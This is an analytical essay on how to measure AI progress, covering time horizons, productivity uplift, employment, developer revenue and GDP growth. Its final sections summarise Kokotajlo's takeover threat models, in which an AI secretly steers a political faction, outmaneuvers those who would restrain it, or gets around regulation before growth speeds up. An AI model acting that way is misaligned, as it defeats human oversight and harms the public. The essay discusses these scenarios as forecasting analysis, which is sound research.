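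That interval makes it hard to tell whether Opus 4.6 was a jump. Its central estimate of 12 hours was twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. With a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, that put Opus 4.6 about two months ahead of the trend. At the bottom of the interval it would be no improvement on GPT-5.2, and at the top it would be about a year ahead of the trend.

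The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The 131-day doubling time comes from METR (2026), which enlarged its task set that January. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. GPT-5's increase equals about 80 days of progress at the new rate.

Equal proportional increases in human time don't necessarily reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimate from the data how difficulty for AI varies with human time, rather than assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The curve is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes, so they conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden jump in horizon within the flat stretch could reflect a small improvement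 in ability. The curve may have other, still unobserved flat or steep stretches on newer, longer tasks.

Outside software, the link between human time and difficulty is weaker. The link was weak for video tasks when METR tried them, and human time did not predict success on the Remote Labor Index. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because its tasks suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, they come mostly from software, and real work is rarely as well specified or as easy to score. The horizon also measures the length of tasks, not the amount of labor a model can replace. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a model with a one-hour horizon could replace a great deal of labor or almost none.

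METR released a new version on November 20, 2026. It adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In that release, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When models had to design new tests for AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

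Horizons on actual work look much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon at two or three hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes the gap to computer-scored tests, which favor clear-cut tasks. It also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly since June than METR's chart implies.

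The criticism of the level is convincing, but the evidence on growth is mixed. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, OpenAI's gains since March amount to one doubling of the 50% horizon every four or five months, close to METR's trend. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hold the success rate down. The kind of work matters as much as its length, since agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks writing code to run models.

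### Counting the extra workers

*Uplift* measures AI assistance as the factor by which it speeds up a worker or a team. Ten programmers with an uplift of 1.5 do the work of fifteen, so AI has in effect added five programmers, or 10 × (1.5 − 1).

This is one reason to track uplift minus one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, does so in its forecasts of when AI will be able to take over programming. AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1, so subtracting 1 sets its contribution to zero. A rise in uplift from 1.1 to 1.2 doubles what AI adds, though uplift grows by only 9%. An exponential curve in uplift itself would also soon fall below 1 when extended back in time, which would imply that earlier AI slowed people down.

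Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, apply the method to Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, in which average coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one went from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold rise that implies a doubling time of about two months. They lengthen this to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the last survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo's median is five months, partly because he defers to colleagues with slower estimates. He estimates that AI could do without human programmers at an uplift of about 20.

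Estimates of current uplift disagree by far more than that. The last column gives the time from each estimate to an uplift of 20, if uplift minus one doubles every five months:

| Estimate | Uplift | Months to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's later developer study, low end | 1.04 | 44 |
| METR's later developer study, high end | 1.2 | 33 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, all AI research labor | 1.7 | 24 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 2 | 21 |
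| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 13 |
| Anthropic Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 4 |

METR's first developer study, in 2025, would give no date. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools, yet believed afterward that the tools had made them 20% faster. METR thinks its later range is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it.

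The two studies measured time on assigned tasks, while Anthropic's surveys asked people how productive they felt. The 2025 gap between perceived and measured productivity is a good reason to discount the reported figures of 4 and 12. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the Slack answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because one person's speedup doesn't translate directly into the same speedup for the company.

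METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated the company's speedup directly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check how METR got from this figure to its conclusions about AI's role.

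A personal speedup of 12 is compatible with a company speedup near 2. If AI makes half of someone's work 12 times faster and doesn't change the other half, the whole job goes only 1.85 times faster. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster staff don't provide. For the same reason, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, consider a 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress, their reading of METR's estimate of AI's effect, a much bigger deal than staff becoming 1.7 times as productive.

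### Which would the company rather lose?

The AI Futures Project also defines a threshold by what a company would choose. An *automated coder* is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test needs no list of tasks or wage weights, because the company weighs quality, cost and speed itself. A company reaches the group's later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

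No company has to make this choice, so the threshold is hard to observe, and test scores are a poor guide to it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August the group doubted whether any finite horizon corresponded to the milestone.

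OpenAI has asked its researchers a smaller version of the question. To keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output is proportional to headcount, a team at 60% strength with agents matches a full team without them, which implies an uplift of about 1.7. An uplift of 20 would mean giving up 95% of the team. The survey records stated preferences that respondents didn't have to act on, but repeating it every quarter would show progress toward the threshold, and a leap in ability could change the answers within weeks.

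The choice test can also mislead about replacement. Most software companies would probably rather lose half their programmers than all their computers, even though computers don't replace programmers. The test works better for AI because programmers without it can still write software, as they did in 2020. But as companies reorganize around agents, working without AI will get harder, and they could become willing to pay more to keep it even if the models don't improve.

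### Better at everything, and the person keeps a job

An AI that is better than a person at every task need not replace that person. Economists explain this with *comparative advantage*, the principle that each worker should do whatever requires giving up the least other work.

Suppose a software company employs one person and has only enough chips to run one AI agent. In an hour, the agent can review 12 pieces of code or answer 6 support tickets, and the person can review 1 or answer 3. A review is worth $20 to the company and a ticket $10. The agent is better at both, but every hour it spends on tickets earns $60 and gives up $240 of reviews, so each ticket costs the company $40 in lost reviews. The company gets $270 an hour with the agent on code and the person on tickets, and $80 with the jobs swapped. It gains from employing the person at any wage below $30 an hour.

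Now suppose chips become plentiful, and the company can run as many agents as it has work for, at $3 an hour each. An agent answers a ticket for 50 cents, so the person would have to work for $1.50 an hour to match it. The person loses the job even though the agent's ability has not changed. A job's survival is therefore weak evidence that AI can't do it, since the job may disappear only because computing power gets cheaper. Comparative advantage also implies that the person will still have some task to do, but the wage may be too low to live on.

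Computing power is still expensive enough for this to matter. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and the top tenth by usage each used $23,000 or more. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but this internal use takes up capacity it could sell to customers.

METR's *expenditure horizon*, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains, combines ability and cost. It is the budget at which an AI and a person get the same improvement. The AI is the better buy at smaller budgets and the person at larger ones. METR tried the measure on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The human figure is very uncertain, and the contest was already highly optimized when the models started, so little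 easy progress remained. The horizon would also rise if engineers' pay rose, even if the AI didn't improve.

### Who uses AI, and who gets hired

Direct evidence on replacement has to come from usage data and employment records. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into *automation*, where the user hands over a task, and *augmentation*, where the user works on it with Claude. The first edition, in February 2025, classified 43% of conversations as automation and 57% as augmentation. In the September 2025 edition, automation made up 77% of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software, compared with about half of use in the chat app. Both groups could use the same models, so much of the difference must have come from how they set up the work.

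The split is also weak evidence about jobs, since a manager who tells Claude to write an email has automated a task without displacing anyone. Anthropic's 2026 "observed exposure" index, which combines usage with capability, doesn't count displaced workers either.

Payroll records come closer to measuring replacement. In 2025, Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to others since late 2022, while pay had hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work, as would be expected if AI were replacing workers. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%, but they found no widespread displacement in the workforce as a whole.

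Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern in the résumés of about 65 million US workers. At companies that advertised jobs for people to integrate generative AI, junior employment fell about 9% relative to other companies within six quarters. Slower hiring accounted for most of the decline, and senior employment continued on its earlier trend.

Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Jobs exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler (2026) included both kinds of exposure in the same analysis of hiring, the estimated effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained. Gan found that white-collar occupations made up mostly of execution grew more slowly in every period he examined since 2012, with no break after 2022. He also found no fall in entry-age employment, but his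 test could not measure hiring, where Hosseini and Lichtinger found the change.

The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly. In early 2023 the best models had time horizons of a few minutes, so if AI caused the first part of the fall, employers must have been acting on what they expected of it. Interest rates and a reversal of pandemic hiring could also have hurt young office workers at that time. The best evidence for AI is that the fall was concentrated in automating occupations, though the remote-work result is strong evidence against it. AI probably caused some of the 19%, but the studies do not show how much.

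For measuring capability, the causes of the employment gap matter more than its size. GDPval's best win-or-tie rate rose from 48% to 74% between September 2025 and February 2026, while the employment gap widened by three points in about a year. A bank that stops hiring junior analysts may have a better model, a cheaper one, or a manager who has decided to cut costs and expects AI to cover the work. A change in ability, price or employers' choices can affect how much replacement is observed, and a large gain in ability can have little effect if companies are slow to act on it.

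## Revenue as the unit

If a bank pays an AI developer $2 million a year and renews the contract, it evidently expects to get at least that much in return. Adding up such payments measures AI in dollars without a task list or a panel of graders. It also avoids the need to explain changes in hiring, since a bank that stops hiring junior analysts may or may not have AI doing their work.

Writing for Epoch AI, Josh You and Lynette Bye argue for this measure in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Customers pay almost $10 billion a month to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives some idea of how useful the models are outside the laboratory. A developer can train a model to do well on a public test, but it is much harder to fake thousands of customers who keep paying. Revenue also covers every use, including work too new to appear on any task list. Each use is weighted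 by how much customers spend on it, so researchers don't have to decide how much one kind of work counts relative to another.

Those weights depend on who has money to spend. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $8 billion, so the measure could change noticeably if one large buyer changed its plans. Free use of a chatbot adds nothing to the measure unless it brings in advertising. Ads in ChatGPT recently reached $3 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal). But advertisers pay for users' attention rather than for the model's work.

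Revenue also misses whatever a company doesn't sell, so a sudden advance kept inside a company would not directly show up in sales. For example, OpenAI withdrew its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed to meet safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Customers could not pay for the model, however capable it was.

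### Price times quantity

Revenue is the product of three things, and capability is only one influence on each of them:

revenue = quantity sold × price

price = value of one unit to the buyer × share of that value the seller keeps

Suppose a developer sells law firms 1,000 contract summaries a month at $5 each, and each summary saves $100 of a paralegal's time. The developer earns $5,000, or 5% of the $100,000 in value created. A rival then forces the price down to 50 cents, and the firms order 5,000 summaries a month. Revenue falls by half, to $2,500, although AI is now doing five times as much work. If the extra summaries are as useful as the original ones, the value created has risen to $500,000 and the developer's share has dropped to 0.5%.

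Revenue can also overstate progress. A developer with no close rival can increase revenue by raising prices without improving its model, and one whose investors tolerate losses can increase sales by charging less than the service costs to run.

Sellers usually keep little of what an innovation is worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the US economy captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. His figure counts only profits above the normal return, so revenue, which also has to cover costs, would be a larger share of the value. For tracking progress, the size of the share matters less than whether it stays constant. If AI developers' revenue were always 5% of the value they created, the two would grow at the same rate. If competition pushes the share down, revenue grows more slowly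 than value.

AI prices have been falling. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the price of a model that could match GPT-3.5 on the MMLU exam questions fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The price per task can also fall while the price per token stays the same, if a new model needs fewer tokens for the same work, as GPT-6.2 Astra did.

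These prices are for a fixed level of ability, but many customers move to each new model, and agents that work for hours use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. Anthropic has told investors that its agent products need more computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. A customer's bill can therefore rise while the price of any particular piece of work falls sharply. If revenue triples in a year in which the price of equivalent work falls to a tenth, customers are getting the equivalent of 30 times as much work.

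### What a run rate counts

Companies and journalists mostly quote *run rates*, which scale up recent revenue to a full year. You and Bye add together OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so that a customer who switches from one to the other doesn't count as growth. The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 7.5-fold since then. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

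The acceleration looks much smaller when measured in years of progress. At the 2025 rate, revenue would have taken a little under ten months to grow from $30 billion to $105 billion. It took about seven and a half, so revenue was roughly two months ahead of its trend.

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, then adding 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). With $4 billion of usage sales over 28 days and $1 billion of monthly subscription income, the run rate would be $64 billion. If a usage customer spent an extra $100 million on a single four-week project, the run rate would rise by $1.3 billion, even if the project never recurred.

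Booked revenue, the money a company records as earned in a period, is lower than the run rate when sales are growing. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a leaked prospectus described by Business Today, although its run rate had reached $9 billion by the end of that year. *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the company then booked $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. The third quarter was 45% above the second, which implies about $4.7 billion for the first quarter and $11.6 billion for the second. Quarterly growth fell from nearly 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. You and Bye also saw signs of slowing within 2026, though they warn that the reported dates and amounts are too rough for precise calculations.

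The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

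This difference led several outlets to overstate OpenAI's run rate by about $20 billion in September 2026. They reported $70 billion, but in October it turned out to be about $50 billion. Investors had started from $40 billion in August and added the 70% growth that OpenAI reported to them. But the $40 billion was already an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method, according to a Financial Times account relayed in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*.

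The correction also affects Epoch's $105 billion total, which was published before the correction and seems to include the $40 billion figure for OpenAI. If OpenAI reached $50 billion by growing 70%, its August figure by its own method was about $29 billion. That would lower the combined total to about $94 billion and annual growth from 7.5-fold to about 6.3-fold, which is still faster than in 2025.

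The latest figures come from sources of uneven quality:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Run rate | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July | Anthropic | $65 billion | Press reports |
| August | OpenAI | $40 billion, restated by Anthropic's method | Investors' estimate |
| September 30 | OpenAI | about $50 billion | Company documents for investors |
| September 30 | Anthropic | $71 billion | Company disclosure |
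| October 31 | Anthropic | $81 billion | Company disclosure |
| End of November | OpenAI | $50 billion | Unnamed people |

Reuters could not immediately verify the November figure, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. If OpenAI's run rate was also about $50 billion at the end of October, the combined run rate was then about $131 billion, or 4.4 times the January level. That pace would mean nearly sixfold growth over a year.

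### Ten times the revenue for every 15 points

Revenue would be more useful as a measure of capability if it had a stable relation to a measure that contains no prices. The AI Futures Project looked for one in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead fitted an exponential curve to the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer, and found that it had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

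growth in revenue = 10^(rise in ECI / 15)

If ECI keeps rising at its recent pace of 14 points a year, this relationship implies that revenue will grow about 8.6 times a year. The forecasters extend the curve to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. Because the forecast ties revenue to ECI instead of to the date, it can slow down if data center construction does, or speed up if AI accelerates AI research.

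The fit can be compared with the reported run rates. The next table takes the rise in the best ECI score from Epoch AI's list of models and calculates the growth that the fit would predict:

| Period | Rise in best ECI score | Growth implied by the fit | Anthropic | Larger of the two companies | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16.5 | 13× | about 10× | 3× | 3.1× |
| 2025 | 12.4 | 6.7× | 9× | 3.8× | 4.7× |
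| January to August 2026 | 7.4 | 3.1× | 7.2× | 3.1× | 3.5× |

OpenAI was the larger company until 2026, when Anthropic overtook it. The fit matches the larger company's growth in 2026 but greatly overpredicts it in 2024 and 2025. It is closer to Anthropic's growth in those two years, but predicts less than half of it in 2026. Anthropic's sales include the cloud providers' share, which makes it look larger relative to OpenAI in 2026.

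Lifland and his colleagues didn't rely heavily on the fit. They pointed out that revenue also depends on profit margin and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers instead of research, and that the relation might not be exponential even if both stayed the same. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow, and their median estimate for current growth was 5 to 7 times a year. They also gave more weight to uplift, the speedup that AI gives programmers, because they had a clearer idea of how much uplift an automated coder would provide than of how much revenue it would earn.

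Another weakness is that the best ECI score has risen in nearly a straight line since late 2024, so any quantity that grew exponentially over that period, such as the number of chips in data centers, would fit the index about as well. To test whether capability drives revenue, the index would have to change pace so that researchers could see whether revenue followed. The fit also can't show how quickly customers would respond to a sudden gain. If a new model raised the best score by 14 points overnight, the formula would predict 8.6 times the revenue, but it is based on years of gradual progress in which customers had time to adjust.

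The AI Futures Project subtitled its November update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, attributes the forecasters' shorter timelines mainly to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that benchmark trends would accelerate as they did. If the index is speeding up, the formula implies faster revenue growth too, and the figure of 14 points a year is already out of date.

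### Why revenue sped up in 2026

In data available up to September 2026, however, the index had not changed pace. Epoch AI's straight line through the best scores of reasoning models passes within about half a point of the scores of both GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Yet the two companies' combined revenue grew faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, under either version of the accounting.

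You and Bye's explanation is that coding agents became good enough to be widely useful around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. They compare this with ChatGPT. OpenAI made $28 million in 2022, when its GPT-3 model was a niche product. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, its run rate reached $1 billion in 2023, then tripled in 2024. If coding agents follow that pattern, the rapid revenue growth of 2026 will slow unless AI crosses another threshold, such as carrying out large projects or automating office work beyond programming.

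The timing fits, and a Morningstar analyst also considers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest driver of the company's growth. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that Claude Code's run rate passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. That was at most 28% of Anthropic's total run rate, which was $9 billion at the end of December and rising quickly. Coding could have brought in much more, because programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools.

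Opus 4.5's ECI score was unremarkable at 150.0, the same as GPT-5's three months earlier and three points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released the week before. If a threshold in coding did set off the boom, it did not show up in the index, perhaps because the index averages over so many other skills. The improvement could also have come from the software around the model, which the index is not designed to measure.

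The rival explanation is that existing capabilities were spreading to more users. You and Bye themselves expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if model progress stopped tomorrow, since many companies have barely begun to use what is already on sale. But the spread of a single product should not make growth accelerate. On the standard S-shaped adoption curve:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − share of eventual customers already reached)

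When growth comes from spreading use, its rate is highest at the start and declines from then on. An increase from 3.1 times a year to 4.7 and then to more than 6 requires another cause, such as a new product with its own adoption curve or customers who spend more each month as they find new uses. Spreading use could well account for much of the level of revenue in 2026, but it explains the acceleration less well.

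Part of the puzzle may come from comparing the industry's best score with revenue growth concentrated in one company. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026. Each score is uncertain by a few points, and Claude Opus 5 failed to beat Fable 5 in July, so the second rate is probably too high. The increase is still in line with the speedup that METR found inside the company. The industry's best score did not show this because OpenAI and Google were ahead for much of the period and Anthropic was catching up.

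Supply may also have affected revenue. Anthropic's prospectus lists difficulty in getting enough computing power among the company's major risks. When demand exceeds what a company's chips can serve, its revenue depends partly on when new data centers open.

Sales records could help distinguish these explanations. If growth came mainly from models crossing a threshold of usefulness, spending by existing customers should jump within weeks of a release, mainly on coding, while other sales continue on their old trend. If growth came from spreading use, sales should climb steadily between releases, including sales of older models, and most of the growth should come from new customers or new departments of existing ones. Token counts and average prices would show whether customers were buying more tokens or paying more per token. Anthropic has disclosed that 11,900 customers each bring in at least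 $100,000, but a count at one date doesn't show when their spending rose or which models they bought.

OpenAI's autumn sales are a rough test of whether capability drives spending. Sales surged after GPT-6 came out in September, as one would expect if it does, but the run rate then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November. The people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal largely blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks into those two flat months, so for most of that time it was selling a well-received model whose spreading use did not raise revenue. The new model scored higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's own test of professional work, and revenue still did not move. Competition could explain both results. Anthropic's run rate grew by $10 billion in October alone, and some of that money may have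 come from customers who would otherwise have spent it at OpenAI.

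## Growth in total output as the unit

Revenue leaves out the value customers get from AI beyond what they pay for it. Total output should in principle include it, so some forecasters define advanced AI by how much faster it makes the world economy grow. They measure growth in *gross world product* (world output for short), the sum of all countries' GDP.

### Two definitions based on growth

Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, defines *transformative AI* as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. World output grows about 3% a year, so her threshold is about 30% a year. At that rate the economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years now. Like Davidson's task share, the definition concerns what AI could do. Software that nobody had installed yet could meet it, so GDP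 statistics alone cannot show whether AI has done so.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines takeoff speed by actual growth in world output. Takeoff is *slow* if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. If output grew 20% a year from 2031 to 2034 and then doubled in 2036, takeoff would be slow. If annual growth jumped almost directly from 3% to 100%, it would be fast. Even a slow takeoff would be very quick by historical standards. Christiano has compared it to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

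Forecasters also use growth to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. David Roodman fitted a model to ten thousand years of world output, and its median projection reaches infinity in 2047. Daniel Kokotajlo calculates that this implies transformative AI around 2037. Others argue that progress is usually continuous, so annual growth should reach 8% well before it reaches 30%. They conclude that if there is no sign of 8% growth, transformative AI must be some way off.

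### Why growth may come last

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to all these uses. He wants to forecast the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could happen well before an AI takeover, for example if people can no longer stop the release of a dangerous system.

Kokotajlo argues that AI is the likely cause of any acceleration in the world economy within the next twenty years or so, because space mining, fusion power and 3D printing are unlikely to speed it up. Faster growth would then be an effect of AI's abilities and would come some time after them. He compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from the trend in global temperatures.

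A point of no return caused by AI would also come some time after AI gained the necessary abilities. But the abilities that let AI escape human control may differ from those that speed up economic growth, and the delays may differ too, so either event could come years before the other. Anyone who expects the two events to come close together needs evidence that both the abilities and the delays match.

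Kokotajlo goes further and expects the point of no return to come before economic growth speeds up. To speed up the world economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than people in many jobs, while an AI that secretly directed a political faction could be worth running at $1 million a day. Companies also need time to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not need to conquer anything if officials believed that its safety training had worked and ignored the people asking for more safeguards, because its position would then improve with time.

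In other scenarios, people keep AI out of the economy. Governments might hoard the best systems during a cold war, or regulation might block the use of AI in most industries until the AI became powerful enough to get around the rules.

The first part of the argument is more convincing. It requires only that abilities and delays can differ, and it applies to any use of GDP as a measure of AI, whether or not the user worries about losing control. The claim that the point of no return will probably come first depends on how hard politics is for AI compared with running factories, which nobody has measured. Kokotajlo describes his arguments as inconclusive.

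### When growth gives the wrong answer

Kokotajlo also proposes a different definition of slow takeoff, based on the conditions people would face before the point of no return. The more of these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff:

- Smaller failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophic one.
- The leading AI systems differ from each other, so they need not all share one flaw.
- Many people are worried about the risks.
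- Several groups are near the front of AI research.
- The world has already become visibly strange.

He then describes two scenarios in which this definition and Christiano's disagree.

In one scenario, companies need several years to deploy each new technology widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI systems are already very profitable, and accidents have alarmed the public. A more capable AI then neutralizes its opponents in much less time, before the economy speeds up. By the time the robots and self-driving cars of earlier years are in wide use, far better technology exists, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though people had years of warning.

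In the other scenario, a government takes over a country's main computing centers and uses them to train a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, so it replaces few workers. But it predicts human behavior better than people do, and it soon outmaneuvers those who might have restrained it. The economy then speeds up gradually, because the AI is expensive and short of computing power, and world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is slow, although people had almost no warning.

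The second scenario is more useful for measuring capability. In it, AI reaches human level in a single leap, but the growth figures rise smoothly because of the price of running the AI.

### The colonial precedent and its critics

Kokotajlo supports the argument with the example of European colonialism. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and growth in world output picked up strongly around 1850. By 1700, however, European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. For many societies, the point of no return came long before growth accelerated.

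Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy and takes seriously an objection to it from Christiano. Growth was already changing by 1700. Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Someone tracking growth in the leading countries, rather than in the whole world, might have noticed something unusual. For the same reason, an AI boom would probably show up in a single country's GDP sooner than in world output.

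The version of the essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, answers three objections. The first is that every proxy is imperfect, and world output at least has a precise value. Kokotajlo prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one, and hopes for better proxies. The second is that profitable uses of AI should come before a point of no return, so their absence is evidence that it is far away, and forecasters could track the value of AI companies instead of world output. Kokotajlo agrees that company value is a much better proxy. The third is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a disaster, so the economy should speed up somewhat first. He replies that this might take automating about 30% of human tasks, and by then AI might well have the skills for at least one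 kind of disaster.

In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products and so have months or years to sell each generation before a much better one exists. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett cited evidence for the opposite view from the growth economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer require costly reorganization, so they may lower output at first.

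Events since 2020 fit parts of both views. AI sales have spread quickly, as Christiano's reply would suggest. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by about $100 billion in the first ten months of 2026. But that is only 0.1% of a $100 trillion world economy, and world growth often varies by more than that from year to year, so the increase would be very hard to find in world output.

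The short post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises a related difficulty. If governments keep AI out of housing and medicine, very capable tools could exist without making everybody rich. The post ends by asking which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. Payroll records or a list of the tasks that people still did by hand would have shown it, but GDP would not, partly because of how statisticians calculate it.

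### What becomes cheap counts for less

In the 1990s William Nordhaus calculated how long people had to work to pay for light. In 1800, using tallow candles, an ordinary worker needed more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, slightly more light than a 60-watt bulb gives in an hour. In 1992, with a compact fluorescent bulb, it took less than half a second, an improvement of about 45,000 times. Conventional price indexes missed nearly all of this because they followed the prices of candles, then kerosene, then electricity, but did not count the fall in the price of light when households switched from one to the next. Nordhaus estimated that they had overstated the change in the price of light by a factor of roughly 1,000.

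Better price data would fix that error. Another effect is part of the design of GDP, and remains even if every price is right. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, sets out the formula for real growth, meaning growth after removing inflation:

real growth = sum over all goods of (share of total spending × growth in quantity)

As AI lowers the price of a task and the task's share of spending shrinks, further progress on it adds less to growth in real output. Suppose translation takes up 0.1% of all spending, AI cuts its price by 90%, and people buy three times as many translations. Weighted by translation's old share of spending, the 200% rise in quantity adds 0.2% to real output. But spending on translation has fallen to 30% of its former level, so its weight is now about 0.03%. Tripling the number of translations again the next year would add only 0.06%.

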